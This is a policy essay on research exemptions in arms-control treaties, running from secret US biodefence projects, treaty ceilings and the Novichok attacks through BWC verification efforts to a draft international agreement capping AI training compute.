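| Bacchus, 1999–2000 | Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon | Built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercial equipment and made about two pounds of harmless bacteria |
| Jefferson, 2001 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planned to reproduce a vaccine-resistant anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it |

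Each project had a plausible defensive reason. The CIA had reports that at least one country was trying to buy the Soviet bomblets, and it built a model only after its spies failed to obtain one. The Pentagon wanted to know how easily terrorists could build a germ factory from ordinary parts. It had also asked for the anthrax strain from Russia, which had repeatedly promised a sample without sending one. If the strain could defeat the American vaccine, vaccinated soldiers would have had less protection than they thought.

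The government based its legal defence on this intent. White House spokesman Ari Fleischer called the research purely defensive and fully in accord with international agreements, according to RFE/RL (2001). International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001) reports a similar statement from Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke. Another official told the New York Times that the treaty allowed research on microbes and munitions for "protective or defensive purposes".

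Critics replied that the official had misread Article I. Its exception for protective purposes covers biological agents, but not weapons or equipment "designed" for hostile use. Enemark argues in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that "designed" refers to how an object is engineered, not what its owner plans to do with it. A rifle used to stir paint, he writes, is still designed to fire bullets. He thinks Clear Vision was the project most likely to have broken the treaty.

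Officials had disagreed about the same point in private. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House found the bomblet tests lawful, but a State Department official argued that the treaty barred even a partial model. Another official said, "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," almost the words Raja Ramanna had used about India's nuclear test. The CIA's best answer was that its model lacked a fuse and other parts and could not have worked as a weapon. It therefore may not have been a weapon under Article I.

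Leonard, who had led the American negotiating team, has been cited on both sides. He told the New York Times that the research, as described to him, was "foolish, but not illegal". But Enemark cites him as saying that the convention was never meant to allow countries to build delivery devices for defence, because a country could then make every part of a weapon in the name of defence. Perhaps Leonard did not consider the incomplete model a delivery device, or perhaps he changed his mind. The stricter reading fits the convention's wording better, and outsiders can apply it without guessing at motives.

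Enemark considers Bacchus legally questionable because the Pentagon had assembled everything it needed to make an agent except a microbe that harms people. He finds Jefferson easier to defend because it involved a gram or less of a strain that Russian scientists had already described in a journal, so the threat existed before the Americans studied it.

A government that creates a new pathogen because an enemy might do so has a weaker case for calling the work defensive. In 1989 the commander of the US Army's main biodefence institute, David Huxsoll, said it would be "absurd" to create disease-causing organisms merely to test treatments. By 2004 the Department of Homeland Security was planning a centre for studying biological threats. One of its deputy directors summarised the work as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark says this list would equally describe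 an offensive program.

Tucker (2004), in *Biological Threat Assessment*, gives three reasons against inventing new threats to study them. Terrorists lacked the skill to produce such organisms. Defenders tend to assume that an enemy will solve technical problems the way they would, so they may prepare for the wrong weapon. The work can also alarm other governments and create something for an insider to steal. Supporters of the research answered that early study shortens the wait for a vaccine or drug. Tucker preferred to seek treatments that work against many diseases and to build the capacity to respond quickly to new ones. His argument is strongest against hypothetical pathogens, and he accepted that defenders might occasionally need to test medicines against a strain another country had already made.

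The agencies that wanted to do this research also judged whether it was lawful. The White House learned of Clear Vision only after it had started, and Pentagon officials never reported the germ factory to it. Former officials said President Clinton was never briefed on any of the projects. Tucker notes that lawyers whose own agency has money at stake may feel pressure to find loopholes. He proposes annual closed hearings in Congress and a review board drawn from several departments.

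### Why secrecy makes defence look like cheating

The United States did not mention any of the three projects in the annual reports it gave other treaty members, which its officials had long held up as a model for other countries. Tucker argues that if Iran had done the same work in secret, the American government would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the convention. In 2005 the State Department did accuse China of keeping parts of an offensive program. Enemark points out that the department's evidence included aerosol studies that Chinese military scientists had published openly.

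The American government had a reason for secrecy, since descriptions of the research could show an enemy which attacks the country was least ready for. National security officials used this argument against the draft inspection protocol, which the Bush administration rejected shortly before the disclosures. But secrecy prevents an honest government from showing what it has done. Other governments then have to guess at its intentions, and most will prepare for the worst.

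Secret defensive research can create what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. If American scientists secretly study a new pathogen, a rival may study it too, at first only to develop a vaccine. The rival's secret laboratory then alarms the Americans. Soviet leaders reasoned similarly about Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

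There is little evidence that the 2001 disclosures had this effect. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found little response from other governments. Leitenberg reports that Chinese officials appeared to believe the United States had an offensive program, and that one of them said in April 2001, five months before the disclosures, that defensive research "can easily be offensive". The Chinese military writing that Leitenberg examined was poorly informed, and one author attributed an invented statement to a Pentagon official. Greater openness might not have persuaded such writers that the American research was defensive. Tucker's warning of a biological arms race is plausible, but he names no country that started or expanded a program because of the American projects.

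### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Russia's 2022 complaint tested the convention's procedures. In June, four months after invading Ukraine, Russia asked for a formal consultative meeting of treaty members. The only previous one was in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest. The Russian Federation's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) traced the projects to a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry.

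According to Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, Russia made four main claims at the meeting in Geneva that September:

- An American patent had possible uses in biological warfare.
- Ukrainian laboratories kept microbes that had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine.
- A Turkish drone could carry equipment able to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol.
- The Defense Threat Reduction Agency had funded Ukrainian laboratories in violation of the convention.

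Chanock's test would require a large stock of virulent organisms or a delivery system connected to the research. A patent is neither, and a culture collection normally holds small samples. The drone was the closest Russia came to showing a delivery system, but a machine that sprays liquid has many uses, and Russia would have had to show that it was connected to a laboratory's work. American funding doesn't show what a project was for. The United States and Ukraine answered the claims in technical presentations.

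The funding agency had also built the germ factory in Nevada. An old secret project like that can make a new charge sound more credible, though it does not support Russia's accusation.

The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *FCM final report* (2022) concludes that members reached no consensus. That wording makes opinion sound more evenly divided than it was. Lentzos counted 42 countries, besides the United States and Ukraine, that rejected Russia's accusations. Eight backed Russia's use of the procedure or thought it had raised questions that needed answers, but only Russia alleged a violation. Another 12 supported the convention without taking sides, and 25 published no view.

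Russia then asked the UN Security Council to investigate, the first time any country had used this part of the convention. It wanted a commission of all fifteen Council members to report within about a month. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and ten countries abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022). A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even if no country had a veto. Norway objected that Russia's documents were mostly its own assertions and interpretations.

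The outcome was sensible, but it depended on countries judging papers that Russia had selected. A UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate, so nobody could clear the laboratories, and Russia can still repeat the charge.

In June 2026 the US director of national intelligence published material on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. This was presumably the declassified material that Russia's defence ministry cited that month. Raymond (2026) called the director's claims misinformation in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, a fact-check for an Irish news site.

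### Inferring purpose from missing safeguards

NTI's INTENT framework of 2025 is an attempt to avoid having to prove hostile intent. Clement Bijl, Yasmin Cürük and Nina Ding, who devised it, would have assessors examine how a facility behaves and judge the risk from that. They use four indicators:

- **Technical risk:** whether the facility has dangerous agents without good reason, or handles them without adequate containment.
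- **Executive oversight:** whether senior staff, training and a biosafety committee keep the work under control.
- **Negligence:** whether the facility lacks safety plans, records, staff vetting or reviews of research that others could misuse.
- **Transparency:** whether it explains its aims, shares its protocols and accepts outside review and audits.

Assessors would score each indicator from Tier 1 (sound practice) to Tier 4 (strong signs of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence), and could then average the scores. A Tier 4 result could justify a formal investigation. The framework rests on the assumption that missing safeguards, such as a justification for the amount of material in storage, can imply intent. A poor grade is meant to be easier for governments to tolerate than an accusation of building weapons.

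The approach gives inspectors something to examine, and it would catch a careless laboratory that endangered its neighbours. It is less reliable as a test of purpose. A weapons institute can have excellent containment and well-trained staff, as some Soviet sites did. If it scored 1 on three indicators and 4 on technical risk, its average would be 1.75, close to the grade for a peaceful laboratory with untidy procedures. An honest laboratory in a poor country might score worse because it could not afford good equipment.

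Because of their secrecy, the agencies behind the American projects would have scored badly on transparency, whatever their motives. The low score would have given other countries good reason for concern, but it would not have shown whether the work was defensive. The framework's creators acknowledge that the convention has no trained auditors or evaluation procedures, and that governments may disagree about what counts as negligence. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) suggests that treaty members agree on warning signs based on the process and scale of the work, and update them regularly.

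### The whaling judgment of 2014

An international court has tested a research exemption in a dispute over whaling. The International Whaling Commission has had a moratorium on commercial whaling since the mid-1980s, but the whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used this clause for JARPA II, an Antarctic program that began in 2005 and aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. The convention also allowed Japan to sell the meat. Australia sued, arguing that the program was commercial whaling in disguise.

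On 31 March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four in *Whaling in the Antarctic*. Japan had argued that the government issuing a whaling permit should largely decide what counted as research. The judges held that the purpose of killing whales "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". They asked whether the program's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims, and declined to examine Japanese officials' private motives.

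The judges accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research. It failed because the killing did not match the aims:

- **Methods:** Japan had not seriously studied whether it could kill fewer whales by using non-lethal methods more.
- **Scale:** The minke target was about twice that of the previous program, although the two had much in common, and Japan did not explain clearly how it had chosen the number.
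- **Conduct:** Japan's whalers killed no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons, and far fewer minkes than planned. Japan kept the same aims and targets anyway.
- **Output:** After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of them.

This method avoids the circularity that troubled Leitenberg in 1970, because a judge can see that a sample size has no clear explanation without first deciding whether to trust Japan. The judges tested the research against Japan's own research plan, using its catch records and publications as evidence.

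The judgment stopped one program, and Japan cancelled its next Antarctic hunt. Japan then excluded disputes over marine life from the court's jurisdiction, which let it avoid a second case, and shortly afterward, in 2015, it started a smaller research program. In 2019 it left the whaling commission, ended its Antarctic hunts and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

A court would struggle to apply the same test to secret weapons research. In the whaling case, the judges had a published plan, catch figures and scientists who answered questions from both sides. A defence ministry might disclose only a general aim, such as protecting soldiers from anthrax, and almost any experiment can seem reasonable for an aim that broad. The court could not judge by publications either, because a genuine classified project may produce none. It also cannot force a government to hand over its files.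 In the court's first case, decided in 1949, Britain withheld naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal.

Reviewers with full access to a secret program could still use the test. They might find Bacchus reasonable, because the Pentagon wanted to know whether someone could build a germ factory from ordinary parts, and it built a small one that made harmless bacteria. If the Pentagon had run the plant for years, or made far more bacteria than it needed to answer that question, the reviewers would have had grounds to object. Clear Vision would need a separate legal decision, because no research purpose could excuse the bomblet if it was a weapon under Article I.

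Tucker's proposed review board could judge whether its own government's research is defensive, though he warned that officials can collude, especially in extreme secrecy. Other countries would learn only that the board had approved the research. To check its finding themselves, they would need inspectors with access to the project's plans, stocks and results.

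## Ceilings, declarations and inspections that narrow an exemption

A research exemption is easier to check if it sets a maximum amount and requires laboratories to report what they hold, because an inspector can then compare a laboratory's stocks with its report. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sets such numerical limits on protective research. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, although John Steinbruner, an American participant, proposed some at the 1989 London meeting.

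### Steinbruner's two thresholds

In his paper, which the National Academy of Sciences kept with the minutes, Steinbruner proposed two limits on stocks of live organisms. A government whose stock exceeded the lower limit would have to disclose and explain it. Anything above the higher limit would be illegal without a specifically agreed exemption.

He measured stocks in ID50s. One ID50 is the dose that infects half of those exposed, so the unit puts strong and weak organisms on the same scale. The limits depended on how dangerous the agent was, and they applied to the average amount held over 90 days.

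| Category | Agents covered | Disclose | Prohibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (extreme) | Quickly kill a high proportion of those infected and spread efficiently between people | Any amount | More than 10⁹ (a billion) ID50s |
| S (serious) | Kill or severely disable many of those infected, but do not spread efficiently | More than 10¹² (a trillion) | More than 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) |
| N (not regulated) | Too weak for significant military use | Name of the agent only | No limit |

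As far as Steinbruner knew, category E was empty. Anthrax is deadly but hardly spreads from person to person, while influenza spreads very well but is normally much less deadly. He wanted governments to watch research closely so that the category stayed empty. Any agent that nobody had classified, including a newly engineered one, would go in category E until governments agreed to move it.

The drafters used two limits, one for disclosure and a higher one on what a laboratory could hold. A single low limit would have stopped useful work, and a single high one would have let large, unexplained stocks go unreported. The Americans told their Soviet colleagues that the numbers were meant to leave most routine laboratory work alone but require disclosure of larger projects. In category S, a laboratory could hold up to a thousand times the disclosure limit as long as its government reported it.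 Some proposed AI agreements treat large training runs similarly.

The lower limit also lets an inspector prove a violation without proving intent, because an unreported stock above the limit breaks the rules even if its owner only wanted to make vaccine. A government with a good reason for the stock loses little by reporting it, so failure to report is itself suspicious.

The limits look very generous, since a trillion ID50s is more than a hundred for every person alive, although no attacker could deliver them that efficiently. Steinbruner wanted to prevent attacks large enough to affect a major military campaign. He thought terrorism was the more probable threat but accepted that his limits would do less to prevent it, because "impractical demands are a serious threat to feasible objectives".

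The 90-day average suits a vaccine maker that grows a large batch and kills it within days. It also lets a laboratory hold ninety times the limit for one day if it holds nothing for the other 89. An inspector would therefore need reliable production records as well as a count of what was in the freezer.

Steinbruner added a rule to protect vaccine work. A laboratory could exceed the ceiling if it stored the live agent alongside at least ten times as much of the same agent in killed or weakened form. It would still have to disclose everything. He expected the cost of making so much harmless material to deter anyone who wanted weapons. It might deter a program starting from nothing, but a country that already made vaccine in bulk would pay little extra, and its allowance of live agent would grow with its vaccine output.

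The plan also called for inspections of listed facilities, reports of unusual outbreaks and a ban on military aircraft and missiles equipped for spraying. Thomas Monath, a virologist from the US Army's biodefence institute, pointed out that the armed forces already used such aircraft against disease-carrying insects. Lederberg observed that the scheme implied an international panel to classify agents and hear requests to exceed the ceilings. The next day, a smaller group from both sides agreed on how to classify the agents they knew about, so classification was feasible, at least among scientists.

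The Soviet Union was running a huge biological weapons program when Steinbruner wrote that neither superpower appeared to have a biological weapons mission in its military doctrine. Under his scheme, the Soviet weapons stocks would presumably have exceeded the ceilings, and the government would have had to disclose engineered strains in any amount. But inspectors would have visited only the sites that the government listed. A reserve production plant with empty fermenters would have been within every limit, because the limits covered only organisms, not the capacity to grow them.

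### What the chemical treaty allows

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, also bans weapons by purpose. It adds lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, which have little or no use outside weapons. Members may still make them for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, within these limits:

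| Activity | Limit in the treaty |
|---|---|
| All Schedule 1 chemicals a country holds for permitted purposes | 1 tonne at any time |
| All it acquires for those purposes | 1 tonne a year |
| Production at its "single small-scale facility" | No reaction vessel above 100 litres; vessels above 5 litres may total 500 litres |
| Production for protective purposes at one other approved facility | 10 kg a year |
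| Production for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes elsewhere | 10 kg a year at each facility |
| Laboratory work for those same three purposes, with no declaration or inspection | Less than 100 g a year at each laboratory |

The last allowance does not cover protective work. A defence laboratory that makes even a few grams of sarin must be one of the country's two approved sites, and the government must declare it. Inspectors from the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), then check the declared quantities. No country has an automatic right to a full tonne, because the stated purpose must also justify the amount.

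A tonne is very little for a large war. Russia alone declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined. The restriction on vessels also limits how fast the small-scale facility could produce an arsenal if the government decided to cheat. Steinbruner's scheme had no equivalent.

### Novichok agents

The Novichok agents, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret, exposed two gaps in this design. The treaty's negotiators did not put the agents on Schedule 1, and Russia did not declare them. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the program, helped reveal it in the Moscow press in 1992, and the Russian authorities prosecuted him.

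In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok agent on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July 2018 after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies involvement. OPCW laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity, but chemical analysis alone could not establish who had made it.

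Novichok weapons were illegal even before the agents were listed, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. But the ceilings and declarations for Schedule 1 apply only to listed chemicals. Until members added Novichok agents in a change that took effect in June 2020, a laboratory could make one without reporting it under those rules. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a related agent, which the OPCW found was still unlisted.

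Steinbruner's default rule would have dealt with this better, since it would have required disclosure of any amount of a new agent. The rule would be hard to apply to chemicals, though, because industry constantly creates new compounds and rarely knows at first how poisonous they are. It would have to cover only chemicals that somebody already had reason to think were highly toxic, and a dishonest government could claim not to have known.

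The Salisbury attack would still have been possible if the agents had been listed earlier, because the poison fitted in a perfume bottle, far below every ceiling for protective work. A government may lawfully make that much to test masks and antidotes. In May 2018 the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, said that a Czech military laboratory had made a small amount of a Novichok-type agent the year before, tested it and destroyed it. An inspector who found a similar amount in a Russian defence laboratory would learn very little about Salisbury, unless Russia had failed to declare it.

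### The inspection nobody has requested

The chemical treaty allows challenge inspections, even at undeclared sites, and the accused country has no right to refuse one. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site's perimeter. The country can also shroud equipment and restrict access to protect secrets.

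No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, explains that the procedure was meant as a deterrent, so a lack of inspections is not in itself a failure. The procedure may have deterred some governments from cheating. But Britain accused Russia of producing and stockpiling Novichok agents and, instead of requesting an inspection, asked the OPCW to identify the poison. The United States has also accused other members of violations without using the procedure.

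Governments are understandably cautious about requesting inspections of undeclared sites. A government that names a site may reveal how it learned about it. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because a few grams of poison would be easy to move in four days, the accused government can claim to be innocent and may request an inspection of its accuser. Each year without a request probably makes the first one look more hostile. These inspections are meant to make up for the main weakness of declarations, but they cannot do so reliably if governments are unwilling to request them.

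### Declarations of biological defence

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports, and experts settled the details in April 1987. According to *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991), each country had to list every laboratory with the highest level of biological containment, as well as specialised defence laboratories with the next level down. The reports gave each laboratory's location, funding, size and work, including the types of organism it used.

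This was a political agreement that did not change the convention's text. Nearly 40 countries had reported by 1991. The Soviet Union declared four military laboratories and eight civilian ones with the highest containment. It also volunteered a military establishment in Sverdlovsk, the city of the 1979 anthrax leak, which it listed as having no containment facilities. The declarations gave other governments addresses and scientific papers to study, while the weapons program stayed hidden.

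According to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, Russia has refused to properly declare that the Soviet program ended. Nobody can compel it to, because no inspectors check the reports.

CBW Events (2025) counted reports from 117 countries by December 2025, about 62 percent of the convention's 189 members and a record for the sixth year in a row. Most of the reports are not public. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites an official count from earlier in the year, when 113 countries had reported and 74 of them had restricted access to their reports. Independent researchers could read the other 39, which came from about a fifth of the membership.

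Even an honest report is hard to use without a visit. At the 1989 London meeting, Alexis Shelokov, a vaccine specialist at the Salk Institute, said that before a visit inspectors should receive floor plans, staff numbers for each building, and details of current projects, the organisms used in them and recent laboratory infections. Inspectors could then check the papers against the building. The teams that visited Biopreparat in 1991 had mainly a defector's account to compare with what they saw.

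### Twenty-one measures and a failed protocol

In 1991 the convention's members asked government experts to study, from a technical standpoint, ways to check compliance. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Some, such as monitoring publications, comparing declarations and using satellites, could be done from a distance. Others, such as interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations and permanent instruments, required access.

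The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) concludes that no single measure could reliably show whether a country was breaking the convention. Combining measures helped in some cases. A declaration, for example, gives an inspector something to check. But the group found that combining measures left some weaknesses in place and could make others worse. It also reported that many measures depended on agreed lists of agents and quantities, which were "difficult to construct at this stage". Steinbruner had offered such lists and quantities four years earlier.

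Three governments told the experts that the access they gave during trial inspections had not compromised confidential commercial information. The Netherlands and Canada had run one trial at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had run another at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. These were friendly exercises at lawful sites, so they showed that a company could tolerate an inspection but did not show that inspectors could detect cheating.

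Formal talks on a legally binding protocol followed a conference in September 1994. The draft in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (2000) had sections on declarations and on investigations of suspicious sites, with a form for reporting current defence programs. The headings for agent lists, equipment and thresholds were still in square brackets, which marked disputed text. After five years of negotiation, governments were closer to agreeing that countries should report their defence work than on how much material it could involve.

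The United States rejected the protocol in 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the text would not improve verification, would do little to deter cheats, and would put national security and business information at risk. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, compare that statement with what he wrote in 2010. He still thought the chemical treaty had been a poor model, but he added that the protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders, and that officials had criticised other countries' ideas without developing their own.

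The American objection was partly right, because visits to declared vaccine plants would not have found a secret weapons site, and a government might have cited a clean inspection in its defense. But the draft also provided for investigations of suspected facilities. Its supporters at the University of Bradford, where Dando and Whitby work, said it was meant to increase confidence in compliance, not to verify compliance with certainty. By that standard, even incomplete information would have improved on the convention's existing measures, which were voluntary reports and the option of complaining to the Security Council.

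### The working group since 2022

Members returned to the subject at their 2022 review conference, where the United States said it was willing to explore "possible verification measures". The conference created a working group to develop measures to strengthen the convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes the group's mandate, under which these could include legally binding measures. The group works by consensus, so any member can block its report.

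Compliance is one of seven subjects on the agenda, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The others include scientific advice, help for poorer countries and national laws. Some of the hardest arguments have been about trade, with exporting countries wanting to keep the right to refuse sales of sensitive equipment and importing countries wanting to challenge refusals.

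By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed to 93.5 percent of the draft report, either formally or in private talks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia were the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, and that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". The percentage probably overstates the progress, because governments may withdraw their consent to any paragraph if the whole report fails.

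Even if governments adopt the report, it will not create inspections or ceilings. It would set up another working group, open to all members, to discuss possible verification methods. Delegates agreed in August on most of what that group would cover. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the Dutch diplomat who led the drafting said that one paragraph concerned agents and toxins, "including quantities". Governments may therefore soon discuss Steinbruner's question again, 37 years after he raised it.

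The working group opened its last scheduled session in Geneva on 7 December 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 review conference could act on their report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

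### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised most specialists because the United States had resisted verification for 24 years. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel advised diplomats to use the president's interest even though AI could not solve the verification problem by itself.

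The American government has published little to explain the proposal. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and that no working paper followed when the convention's members met that December. American officials instead held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end of his speech. CBW Events' daily accounts of the August 2026 session describe several American interventions, but none about an AI verification system.

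AI could still help check countries' reports. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a one-year voluntary trial in which software would compare the reports with public budgets, purchases and publications, and human analysts would follow up anything odd. The software would have the most data on countries that publish the most, so it might raise more questions about an open democracy than about a secretive state. It could detect that a laboratory had stopped publishing, but someone would still have to go there to find out why.

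### Which abuses a ceiling catches

A ceiling works best against stockpiling and large-scale production, because inspectors can easily tell one tonne of nerve agent from forty thousand tonnes and don't have to establish what the excess is for. Ceilings also make some diversion riskier. If a defence laboratory must account for each gram it makes, a scientist who takes some for a weapons project has to falsify records that inspectors will read. Such accounting works less well for microbes, because a thief can take a trace too small to measure and grow more elsewhere.

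The Soviet Union would not have declared a secret site such as its plant at Omutninsk, which had a cover story about pesticides. A ceiling would have made the case against the plant simpler once somebody got inside, since an undeclared stock would have been a violation in itself. Getting inside would still have required a defector's help or a challenge inspection.

Small quantities are enough for an assassination and for much of the research that makes a later weapons program possible. A laboratory can learn to make an agent, test it and record the results without approaching a tonne or a trillion doses, then destroy the sample and keep the knowledge. Limits on equipment, such as the chemical treaty's restriction on vessels, slow the next step by making the government build a larger plant, but only if ordinary industry does not already have the equipment. The International Science Council's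 2025 paper *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* argues that pathogen lists and facility inspections are increasingly inadequate as biotechnology and AI advance. A ceiling on stocks is weakest where a small team can go quickly from a permitted sample to a usable weapon, because the team might cross the limit only days before the weapon is ready.

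## What research the proposed AI bans would allow, and who would run it

Proposals to ban advanced AI also set ceilings, but on the computation used to train a model. The most detailed is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the text with a commentary on each article. No government has adopted the agreement.

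The MIRI draft bans artificial superintelligence, defined as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", but not agents as such. It limits training, meaning any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Connecting an existing model to other software and letting it act on its own changes none of those numbers, so today's agents could keep running, although inspectors would monitor the larger clusters of chips. A ban on agentic AI would need a further rule about how people use models. The draft is still a useful guide to such a ban, because its drafters had to decide which experiments to allow, how large they could be and who would approve them.

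### How large a training run may be

The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform.

| Training run | Total computation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Any | Above 10²² FLOP, up to the limits below | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
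| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much computation as the upper limit allows. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. The limit for retraining existing models is lower because many of them are public. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, but governments can restrict the large clusters of chips needed to retrain it extensively.

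The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft instead limits the computation used in training, a substitute that gets worse with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that originally needed 27 times as much computation. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods.

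Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, a government must give the agreement's technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. The rule applies to every member, so a laboratory in France or India would need permission from two foreign governments. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, each government judges its own research.

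### Exceptions to the limits

The main research exemption, a paragraph in the article on training, lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Exempt training runs may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight. The body may instead grant a presumption of approval for runs between the monitored and prohibited levels.

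The paragraph sets no upper limit on the size of an exempt training run, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a country to hold at most a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals. The paragraph also does not limit the number of exempt runs, name the laboratories that may conduct them or require anyone to delete the resulting model.

The safeguard is that any member of the executive council overseeing the technical body can veto its decisions. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so neither could obtain an exemption over the other's objection, and no other country would have a vote. The veto is better than letting governments exempt themselves, but it depends on the two countries remaining suspicious of each other. They could trade approvals, or both decide that they want a larger model.

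The term "safety evaluations" could also cover a wide range of research. Testing a finished model usually takes little or no training, but a researcher who wanted to know whether larger models deceive their supervisors more often might have to train a larger one. The experiment would then produce the kind of system the agreement is meant to prevent. The CIA's model of a Soviet bomblet raised a similar problem, but it lacked the parts it needed to work as a weapon, while a large AI model trained for a safety experiment would presumably work.

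At data centres important to national security, the technical body could use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not accept ordinary monitoring, and they recognise that other members might think the difference unfair. They also warn that chip owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring, so reliable checks would require inspectors on site or chips that are switched off. Military data centres would therefore get more of the monitoring that the drafters trust least. Russia's refusal to open its military biological laboratories suggests that governments would make full use of such a clause.

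### Controlled and prohibited research

A separate article covers research that could undermine the limits even if nobody conducted a large training run. It restricts four kinds of work:

- Training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop.
- Methods for training outside monitored facilities or getting around the computation limits.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
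- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research may continue if the government monitors it and makes it available for international review. Members may not conduct, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The draft does not assign any of the four kinds of work to either class, so the size of this second exemption would depend on later decisions by officials. The director-general could also change the boundaries immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days.

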